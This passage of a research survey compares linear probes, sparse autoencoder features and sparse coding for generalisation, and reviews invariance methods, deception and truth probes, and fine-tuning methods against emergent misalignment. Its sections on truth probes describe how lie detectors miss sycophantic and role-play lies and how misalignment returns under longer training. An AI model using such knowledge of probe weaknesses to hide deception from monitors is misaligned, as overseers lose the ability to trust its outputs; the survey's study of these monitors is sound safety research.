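The results therefore conflict less than the papers' conclusions do. SAE features did best when the classifier could use all of them, or when the baseline had less information. Interpretability contributes least under these same conditions. The DINOv2 classifier combines about 12,000 features, far too many for a person to check. The probes with few enough features to inspect usually did worse than the linear probe.

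### New combinations of familiar features

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, explain how both linear probes and SAEs could fail even if every feature kept its meaning. Their argument starts from superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if only a few are active at a time. If z lists the strengths of the features, the activations are

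y = Wz

where each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature.

Their smallest example has three features in two dimensions, with two features active at a time, each with a strength between 0 and 1. The training data contain features 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. The label is "yes" if z₁ is above 0.5, so it is linear in the features. To make the example computable, we can choose the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), which give the activations

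y = (z₁ − z₃, z₂ − z₃)

Now take a linear probe that answers "yes" if the first activation is above 0.5.

| Active features | First activation | Probe's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (training) | z₁ | All correct |
| 2 and 3 (training) | −z₃ | All correct, since the label is always "no" |
| 1 and 3 (new) | z₁ − z₃ | Wrong if z₁ is above 0.5 but z₁ − z₃ is not |

With z₁ = 0.9 and z₃ = 0.6, for example, the first activation is 0.3 and the probe wrongly outputs "no". If all strengths are equally likely, it misses three quarters of the "yes" cases in the new combination, although it made no mistakes in training. No other linear probe gets all three combinations right, because the correct boundary bends from y₁ = 0.5 for features 1 and 2 to y₁ − y₂ = 0.5 for features 1 and 3.

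Sparse coding avoids this by solving a small problem for each input, namely which few features, at which strengths, would produce these activations. In its general form it chooses the code h that minimises

½‖y − Wh‖² + λ Σ |hᵢ|

In the example, the activations are (0.3, −0.6). The strengths that produce them have the form (0.3 + t, t − 0.6, t), and since none can be negative, t must be at least 0.6. The total is smallest when t = 0.6, which gives the true strengths of 0.9, 0 and 0.6, even though features 1 and 3 never occurred together in training.

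An SAE has the same aim, but its encoder is a fixed function fitted to the combinations seen in training. Simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggested that the problem was the dictionary, the SAE's estimate of the directions in W, rather than the encoder, which they had first suspected. Many of the learned directions were substantially wrong, and replacing the encoder with sparse coding on the same dictionary did not help. With the true directions, sparse coding was about 97% accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 features. When it had to learn the directions, it was 92% accurate for up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it was less accurate than the probe when there were many more features.

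How much this matters for real language models depends on how many features their activations represent relative to the number of dimensions. Suppose a model has a million features, with 100 active at a time. By the paper's estimate, which ignores constant factors, sparse coding would need about 920 dimensions to recover them and a linear readout about 20,000. A typical model has around 4,000, which by this estimate is enough for sparse coding but too few for a linear readout.

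The evidence from real models is weaker. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8% accuracy, linear probes 95.6% and SAE features 94.6%, but the training and test data came from the same distribution. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. Smith and colleagues' linear probe also transferred almost perfectly to new jailbreaks, so unfamiliar inputs don't always produce this failure. The argument also doesn't explain why the "living room" feature was inactive on the French phrase.

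### Probes for truth and deception

If a language model internally represents a statement as false while asserting it, a probe could in principle detect the lie. The probe has to work on topics and situations outside its training data.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, 2026) trained a linear probe on each of five kinds of true and false statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. On Llama 3.3 70B, each probe also worked well on the other four kinds. But the probes did little better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.55, on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt asks it to play a dishonest person, so a true statement counts as the lie.

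A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists that training on one dataset fails to find. However, every domain supplied training data, so this result doesn't show how the probe would do on a new domain. The direction also can't simply represent truth, because the true statements in the role-play data are labelled "lie".

Ying and colleagues could account for nearly all of the variation in transfer with one measure of how similar two probes are,

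wₐᵀΣw_b / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ · w_bᵀΣw_b)

where wₐ and w_b are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. It explained 98% of the variation in AUC, against 56% for the ordinary angle between the weights. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the close fit is not very surprising. A probe whose scores agree with those of a good probe for the new domain will also do well there. Calculating it requires a probe already trained on that domain, so it cannot predict transfer to a domain without labels.

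Pushing the activations along a direction specific to one domain made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing them along the general direction, which transferred best, made its performance slightly worse. As with other probes, being able to read information from the activations doesn't mean that the model relies on it.

Sometimes the training data cannot determine what a truth probe should measure. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a game in which a model cooperates in some contexts and deceives in others. In the cooperative contexts, the model's answer is always the correct one, just as the coin and the end wall always appeared together in CoinRun. A probe trained only on those contexts may track either the correct answer or the model's answer. If it tracks the model's answer, it scores below chance when the model lies, even though the activations still contain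 the truth. The paper recommends training on both honest and deceptive contexts where labelled examples exist.

A probe can similarly learn the format of prompts instead of the feature it is meant to detect. Some researchers train probes to detect whether a model represents its situation as a test. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) shows that if all the test prompts look like benchmark questions and all the others look like casual chat, a probe can reach nearly 100% accuracy from the format alone. The paper proposes including both formats under both labels. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for harmful prompts were over 98% accurate on familiar data but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on shifted data, and attributes the drop to the probes' reliance on superficial patterns.

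This seems to contradict the near-perfect probe of Smith and colleagues, but they had removed formatting differences from their data and measured AUC, which depends only on how the examples rank. A probe can rank new examples correctly and still misclassify most of them if all their scores move to one side of the threshold.

All these failures might come from the probe and not from the model's own representation. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested between these explanations by training new probes on each altered version of their statements. They added typing errors, negated the statements, changed the word order or translated them into French and Spanish. On simple statements in their original form, probes of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. AUC fell as the text departed further from ordinary English, even though each probe had trained on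 text altered in the same way. A probe that learned the wrong direction from the original text therefore cannot explain the decline. A nonlinear probe and the model's own true-or-false answers showed the same decline, so a poor readout is also unlikely to explain it.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a statement's representation along a linear direction can switch from factual to non-factual over a conversation, or the reverse. This happened to information relevant to the conversation, while representations of general knowledge mostly stayed the same. Pushing the activations along the same direction can also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. Someone who had checked the feature's meaning at the start would therefore misread it later.

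A more encouraging result comes from *Rift* (2026), where a probe trained on lies in English detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUC of 1.0, even when the prompts had the same length. The contrast with the "living room" feature suggests that transfer between languages depends on whether a feature responds to a particular phrase or to something more abstract. Transfer between families of models was more fragile once prompt length was controlled. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) notes that existing deception probes often mistakenly flag fiction and role-play.

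Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short inputs can fail on very long ones if they average over all the tokens. Combining the tokens differently largely fixes this, so the problem with length is mostly in how the probe reads out the information.

A probe with a high AUC can also miss too many cases to be useful in practice. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification in records of an AI agent's work, using the activations of a second model that processed the records. The AUC was 0.979. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe detected 56.8% of the records with falsification. At 1% false alarms, it detected only 18.9%.

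### Detecting that the data have shifted

Features that behave differently on new data can still be useful as a warning. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train SAEs on several layers of an image classifier and store the average feature activity for each class. When a new image arrives, they compare its features with the average for the class that the network predicts. In layer l the score is

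s_l = (z_l · μ_l) / (‖z_l‖ ‖μ_l‖)

where z_l is the image's feature activity and μ_l is the class average. If the mean score over the layers is too low, the method flags the image as unfamiliar.

With a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the method detected images from outside ImageNet's classes with an average AUC of 0.924 over eight datasets, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven earlier methods. With ResNet-50 its lead was negligible, at 0.896 against 0.893. Detection was hardest on SSB-Hard, whose images resemble ImageNet's. The method scored 0.726 there with the transformer, but only 0.643 with ResNet-50, compared with 0.725 for an earlier method using ResNet-50.

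Much of the benefit comes from using intermediate layers. Blurred or otherwise corrupted images were clearly separate from normal images in some earlier layers of the transformer but overlapped with them in the last one. Intermediate layers also helped a nearest-neighbour method that used raw activations, so this benefit does not require SAE features.

Karmacharya and colleagues also had a vision-language model describe each feature from the 25 ImageNet images that activated it most. Among the images that activated a feature, its description fit ImageNet images better than shifted ones. A description that people have verified on familiar data can therefore become less accurate when the classifier's predictions also become less reliable.

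## Using several environments to search for robust features

A feature can have a clear description and do well on familiar data, yet fail on data from another source. But networks often contain features that do generalise, since refitting only the last layer can restore much of the accuracy lost when the data shifts. A more modest use of invariance could therefore be to use several environments to find the stable features in an existing network, instead of training a whole network to be invariant.

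### Testing features for drift

The search could work as follows.

1. Collect labelled data from several environments and set one environment aside.
2. List candidate features, such as the entries of a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) dictionary.
3. In each remaining environment, measure how often the label is "yes" when a feature is active.
4. Discard the features for which this share differs between environments by more than chance would explain.
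5. Fit a new last layer to the remaining features.
6. Test the result once on the environment set aside.

This resembles invariant causal prediction, with a network's features in place of measured variables. Testing features one at a time also avoids having to test a huge number of subsets. But a true cause can look unstable when the test leaves out the other causes.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the test. Each feature is active on 1,000 examples in each of two environments, and the two labels are equally common in both. If the shares are p₁ and p₂ and there are n active examples per environment, the standard error of their difference is

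√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

| Feature | Correct in environment 1 | Correct in environment 2 | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 1.6 points | 6.3 |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 1.9 points | 0 |
| Watermark | 75% | 77% | 1.9 points | 1.0 |

Among 131,072 perfectly stable features, roughly the number that Heindrich and colleagues searched, about eight would differ by more than four standard errors by chance. Keeping the probability of any false alarm below 5% requires raising the threshold to about 5.1 standard errors. Colour still exceeds this threshold, so the filter discards it. If colour predicts the label correctly only 10% of the time in the held-out environment, a last layer that relies on colour is 10% accurate there, while one refitted to shape is 75% accurate.

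The watermark passes the test, although it drifts by two points. Detecting a drift that small even half the time would take about 24,000 active examples per environment. For shape, two observed shares of 75% are compatible with a true difference of nearly four points in either direction, or about ten points if the claim must hold for all 131,072 features at once. Failing to detect drift therefore doesn't prove invariance. Rare features are even harder to test. If a feature is active in one text in a thousand, reaching 1,000 active examples takes a million labelled texts per environment.

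Small drifts can also add up. Suppose 101 features err independently, and each is right 55% of the time in one environment and 53% in the other. No single feature would fail the test, but a majority vote of all of them would be right about 84% of the time in the first environment and 73% in the second. It therefore makes sense to test the refitted classifier for drift as well. This takes one test instead of 131,072, so it can detect much smaller changes.

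Features may also drift together for a harmless reason. If two thirds of the examples in the second environment have the label that shape indicates, an unchanged shape detector's predictions of that label go from 75% to 86% correct, and the filter discards it. Resampling each environment to equal label shares prevents this, provided that the features within each class look the same across environments.

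### Training only the last layer for invariance

The experiments in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* come close to testing the refitting step. The researchers froze DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and trained only a linear last layer on its 768 features, with either ordinary training (ERM) or the IRMv1 penalty. The penalty can reduce the weight on combinations of features whose relationship to the label changes between environments, but it doesn't discard any feature outright.

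The experiments used three text datasets, with shortcuts planted in three ways on each. In one version, an inserted word agreed with the label in 70% of the texts in one training environment and 90% in the other, and always disagreed with it in the test data. IRMv1 was more accurate than ERM on test data with the shortcut reversed in all nine settings, by between 7 and 58 percentage points. On data resembling the training data, it was less accurate in all nine, by between 2 and 12 points. When the shortcut was equally strong in both training environments, there was no difference for IRMv1 to use, and it behaved like ERM.

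A more natural shortcut came from Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies in which gender correlates with profession. Each task paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one. The biographies matched these stereotypes 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and never at test. Averaged over ten pairs, test accuracy was 43% with ERM and 79% with IRMv1. IRMv1 raised accuracy from 35% to 84% for physicians and nurses, but only from 8% to 47%, still below chance, for attorneys and paralegals.

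These results show that a frozen representation can contain enough stable information for an invariance penalty to work. However, the researchers created the environments by resampling the biographies according to gender, and a developer with those gender labels could balance the data instead. The paper also describes earlier work on language inference, in which IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text but did better when researchers built environments that differed in a known bias.

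### When every example fits the shortcut

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use human judgement to filter out shortcuts that hold in all the available data. They also worked with Bias in Bios, but trained their classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The classifier read the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps.

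1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each SAE feature were zero, and keep the features with a large effect. This left 67.
2. Look at the texts that activate each feature and the words it makes more likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers rejected 55 features, including some that promote words associated with women.
3. Set the rejected features to zero.
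4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

The classifier's test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table also gives the classifier's accuracy at predicting gender, which should be close to 50% if it ignores gender.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
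| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The concept bottleneck is a classifier whose only input is how closely a text matches a list of concepts. The methods in the two rows before the last find the features or neurons that matter most for predicting gender, using balanced, labelled data that SHIFT is not given. Selection by human judgement did as well as this statistical selection on average and 13 points better on the worst group.

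SHIFT succeeded even though SAE probes often did worse than linear probes on shifted data. One likely reason is that SHIFT uses SAE features only to decide what to delete and leaves the rest of the activations in place, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

The test was favourable in other ways. Marks and colleagues knew which shortcut they had built into the data, and most people would agree that gender is irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. People might find it much harder to recognise a trace of a particular hospital's scanner. The experiment also covered only one pair of professions and one small model.

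### Blocking features during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can teach it behaviour outside that task. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. In this method, researchers label directions in the model's activations as unwanted concepts, then delete those directions throughout fine-tuning so that the model can't learn to rely on them.

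*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) compares CAFT with the paper's own method, GRASP, on a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The intended task is writing insecure code, so a higher score in the last column means the model learned more of it. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 39.9%.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code on new prompts |
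|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with SAE features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, three passes through the data | 0.0% | 92.3% |

CAFT with principal components removed most of the misalignment but cost nine points on the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that deleting a feature is too drastic, because the pretrained model may need it for legitimate purposes. GRASP therefore leaves the feature in place and tries to prevent fine-tuning from increasing the model's reliance on it. It first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the strongest direction of change in each adapted weight matrix, given by two unit vectors u and v. It then starts again from the original model and replaces each gradient G with

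G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ

which removes the part of the update along that direction.

GRASP needs no labels for the unwanted trait and no second environment, but it assumes that the trait causes the largest coherent change in the weights. If the intended task did, GRASP would block part of the task. The paper suggests inspecting the direction before removing it, which again requires human judgement.

This example has a second environment. In earlier work, researchers fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code, presented as teaching material, and the model did not become misaligned. The task is the same in both datasets, but the apparent intention behind it differs. Comparing features between them might therefore expose the unwanted trait directly.

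Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise individual SAE features during fine-tuning. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after training on bad financial advice, and looked for features whose activity had changed. They kept 20 that could both cause misalignment when turned up or down in the original model and reduce it when changed the opposite way in the misaligned one. For a feature whose activity rises with misalignment, the penalty is

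max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is its current activity and z₀ its activity in the original model. The feature can keep its old role, but any increase adds to the loss.

Penalising the same 20 features also reduced misalignment when the researchers fine-tuned the model on other kinds of bad advice and on vulnerable code. On average across six domains, misalignment fell by 93%, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the intended task fell by about 4%. This trade-off was better than with four alternatives, including steering the activations and penalising changes in the model's output. Penalising random features, or features chosen only by how much their activity had changed, reduced misalignment partially at best.

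With longer training, however, misalignment gradually returned. Freezing the layers above the blocked one didn't prevent this. A new search of the same layer found other features that could control misalignment, and also blocking those kept misalignment lower. A fixed list of blocked features may therefore stop working if the rest of the network can keep learning. Refitting only the last layer of a frozen network avoids that problem, although the remaining features may still contain the same information in another form.

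### Comparing gradients instead of features

Researchers can also use environments to filter what a network learns at each training step. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) apply this to distillation, in which a small model learns from reasoning written by a larger one, in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*. They used GPT-4.5 to rewrite each problem as four problems with the same logical structure, set in mathematics, medicine, law and science, and treated these subjects as the environments.

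For each weight, they compute the gradient in all four subjects and multiply the average by

exp(−τV)

where V is the variance of the four gradients and τ is 0.5. If the gradients are 1, 1, 1 and 1, the variance is zero and the update keeps its full size. If they are 3, 1, 1 and −1, the average is the same but the variance is 2, so the update shrinks to 37%.

The table gives the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters on the shifted version of ARB, a set of advanced reasoning problems.

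| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 65.1% |
| IRM | 69.1% |
| V-REx | 69.8% |
| Best of eight baselines | 73.2% |
| Mask, with unrelated problems grouped together | 73.6% |
| Matched problems, plain average of gradients | 75.1% |
| Matched problems with mask | 79.4% |

The mask accounts for only about four points of the 14-point gain over ERM. Plain averaging accounts for the rest, and it beats all eight baselines without the mask. The paper describes its ERM baseline as training on the same four-subject data, and ERM also minimises an average over the subjects, so the ten-point gap between ERM and plain averaging needs an explanation that the paper doesn't give.

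The size of the mask's effect is also puzzling, because V depends on the scale of the gradients. If individual gradients are around 0.01, as they easily can be in a large model, the mask stays above 0.999 and has almost no effect. The published algorithm does not rescale the gradients. The test environment was also not cleanly held out. Cheng and colleagues withheld ARB's law and biology problems from training, but law is one of the four subjects whose training problems they rewrote.

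In one of their checks, accuracy on ARB rose from 79.4% to 89.2% when different versions of the same problem could appear in both the training and test data. A held-out environment should therefore not contain close variants of the training examples.

### Invariance in reward models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that scores answers by predicting which ones people prefer. If people chose answer A over answer B, training increases

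σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the score and σ turns the difference into a probability. If the preferred answers also tend to be longer or more flattering, the reward model may learn to reward length or flattery.

In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) penalise such shortcuts using the squared correlation between the reward and each listed attribute within a batch of answers. They also adjust the margin between two answers' scores according to how similar the answers' attributes are. They measure length and variety of vocabulary with simple rules, and use GPT-4o to rate attributes such as sycophancy.

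Their method scored 87.8 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 87.0 for the best other method and 83.6 for ordinary training with the same base model. On RM-Bench, which includes misleading differences in style, it scored 71.0, against 70.1 for the next best model. The models in that comparison had different training data, so a lead of 0.9 points is weak evidence for the penalty. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, it scored 46.9%, which is below chance, while another model reached 53.0%. The method's reward had close to zero correlation with length, tone and sycophancy, so removing these correlations was not enough to make it reliable on hard cases.

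This is invariance to attributes someone listed in advance, not invariance across environments. The choice of attributes matters a great deal, since Ye and colleagues also list creativity and helpfulness, which a reward model should presumably reward in many situations. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) has the related aim of reducing reward models' reliance on length and style.

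*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) takes an approach closer to IRM, inferring a reward function from the behaviour of experts. Adding an invariance penalty improved the resulting policies when they transferred to a new setting. But the right penalty weight depended strongly on the data, and the paper describes causally invariant features as overly conservative.

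### Unstable features that are worth keeping

Discarding every feature that drifts can remove information that a model needs to interpret the others. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, give a simple model of this problem in medicine. Let S be 1 if a patient has a disease and −1 otherwise, and let B be 1 for older patients and −1 for younger ones. A measurement D responds to both:

D = S + B + noise

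where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose that age matches disease in 90% of the patients at one hospital and 10% at another, because the hospitals enrol different people. The table gives the errors of two of their rules, and of a rule that uses the measurement alone.

| Positive value means disease | Error at first hospital | Error at second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Age, B | 10% | 90% |
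| Measurement, D | 5% | 45% |
| Measurement adjusted for age, D − B | 2.3% | 2.3% |

A filter that tests features one at a time would discard both age and the measurement, although together they give an excellent and completely stable diagnosis. It would keep the age-adjusted measurement if the network happened to compute it, so the result depends on the list of candidate features as much as on the test.

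DISCERN keeps unstable background factors as context. It estimates how the features of patients in the same disease state differ between hospitals, then subtracts the evidence for disease that comes from those differences alone. In simulations where the link between age-like factors and disease reversed, this raised the AUC for detecting the disease state from 0.043 to 0.883. Adjusting for a random direction instead improved the AUC only slightly.

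The adjustment worsens predictions when the shortcut still works. In a simulated hospital where the link was stronger than in training, the unadjusted model had an AUC of 0.995 and DISCERN 0.880. These simulations also supplied the true underlying variables; when the model had to learn its own features from the data, the AUC under reversal was only 0.118, and better-fitting features hardly helped. On real intensive-care records from two databases, the full system predicted deaths better than ERM, with AUC gains of 0.036 in one direction and 0.035 in the other. Zhu and colleagues call these results exploratory, partly because they had inspected some of the test data during development.

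### Human judgement or statistical comparison

A statistical comparison can find a shortcut that nobody suspects, but only if the shortcut's relation to the label varies in the available data. If that relation never varies, a person can still reject the shortcut, provided they recognise it and know that it is irrelevant.

In Bias in Bios, people could identify the gender features even when gender predicted the label perfectly. IRMv1 needed such a link to vary across environments, but nobody had to inspect the features. People can also approve features with misleading descriptions, such as the "living room" feature that didn't respond to French, or discard useful features that they can't recognise.

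Testing features one at a time may need fewer environments than IRM. The linear theorem for IRM requires more environments than there are spurious dimensions, partly because two unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Individual testing discards both features before they can be combined, so two environments are enough in principle if every shortcut differs between them. This advantage disappears if the combination is itself one of the candidate features.

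Choosing environments that differ in the right way also requires judgement. Hospitals, cameras and years are natural divisions, but a shortcut may be equally strong in all of them. Combining the two filters can help. A statistical test can reduce 131,072 features to a much shorter list, and people can then inspect the ones with the most influence on the classifier. If a feature looks suspicious, they can collect examples that break its correlation with the label. In the biographies, for instance, if they found a feature for female-associated words, they could look for female professors and male nurses.

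None of these studies compares the two filters on the same network and data. Bias in Bios could be used to test them directly, with one SAE and two training environments, where gender is linked to profession more strongly in one than in the other. One group would select features by reading their descriptions and another by measuring drift, and both would fix their choices before seeing a third environment with the link reversed. Repeating the test with equally strong links in both training environments would show how much human judgement adds when comparing the environments cannot reveal the shortcut.
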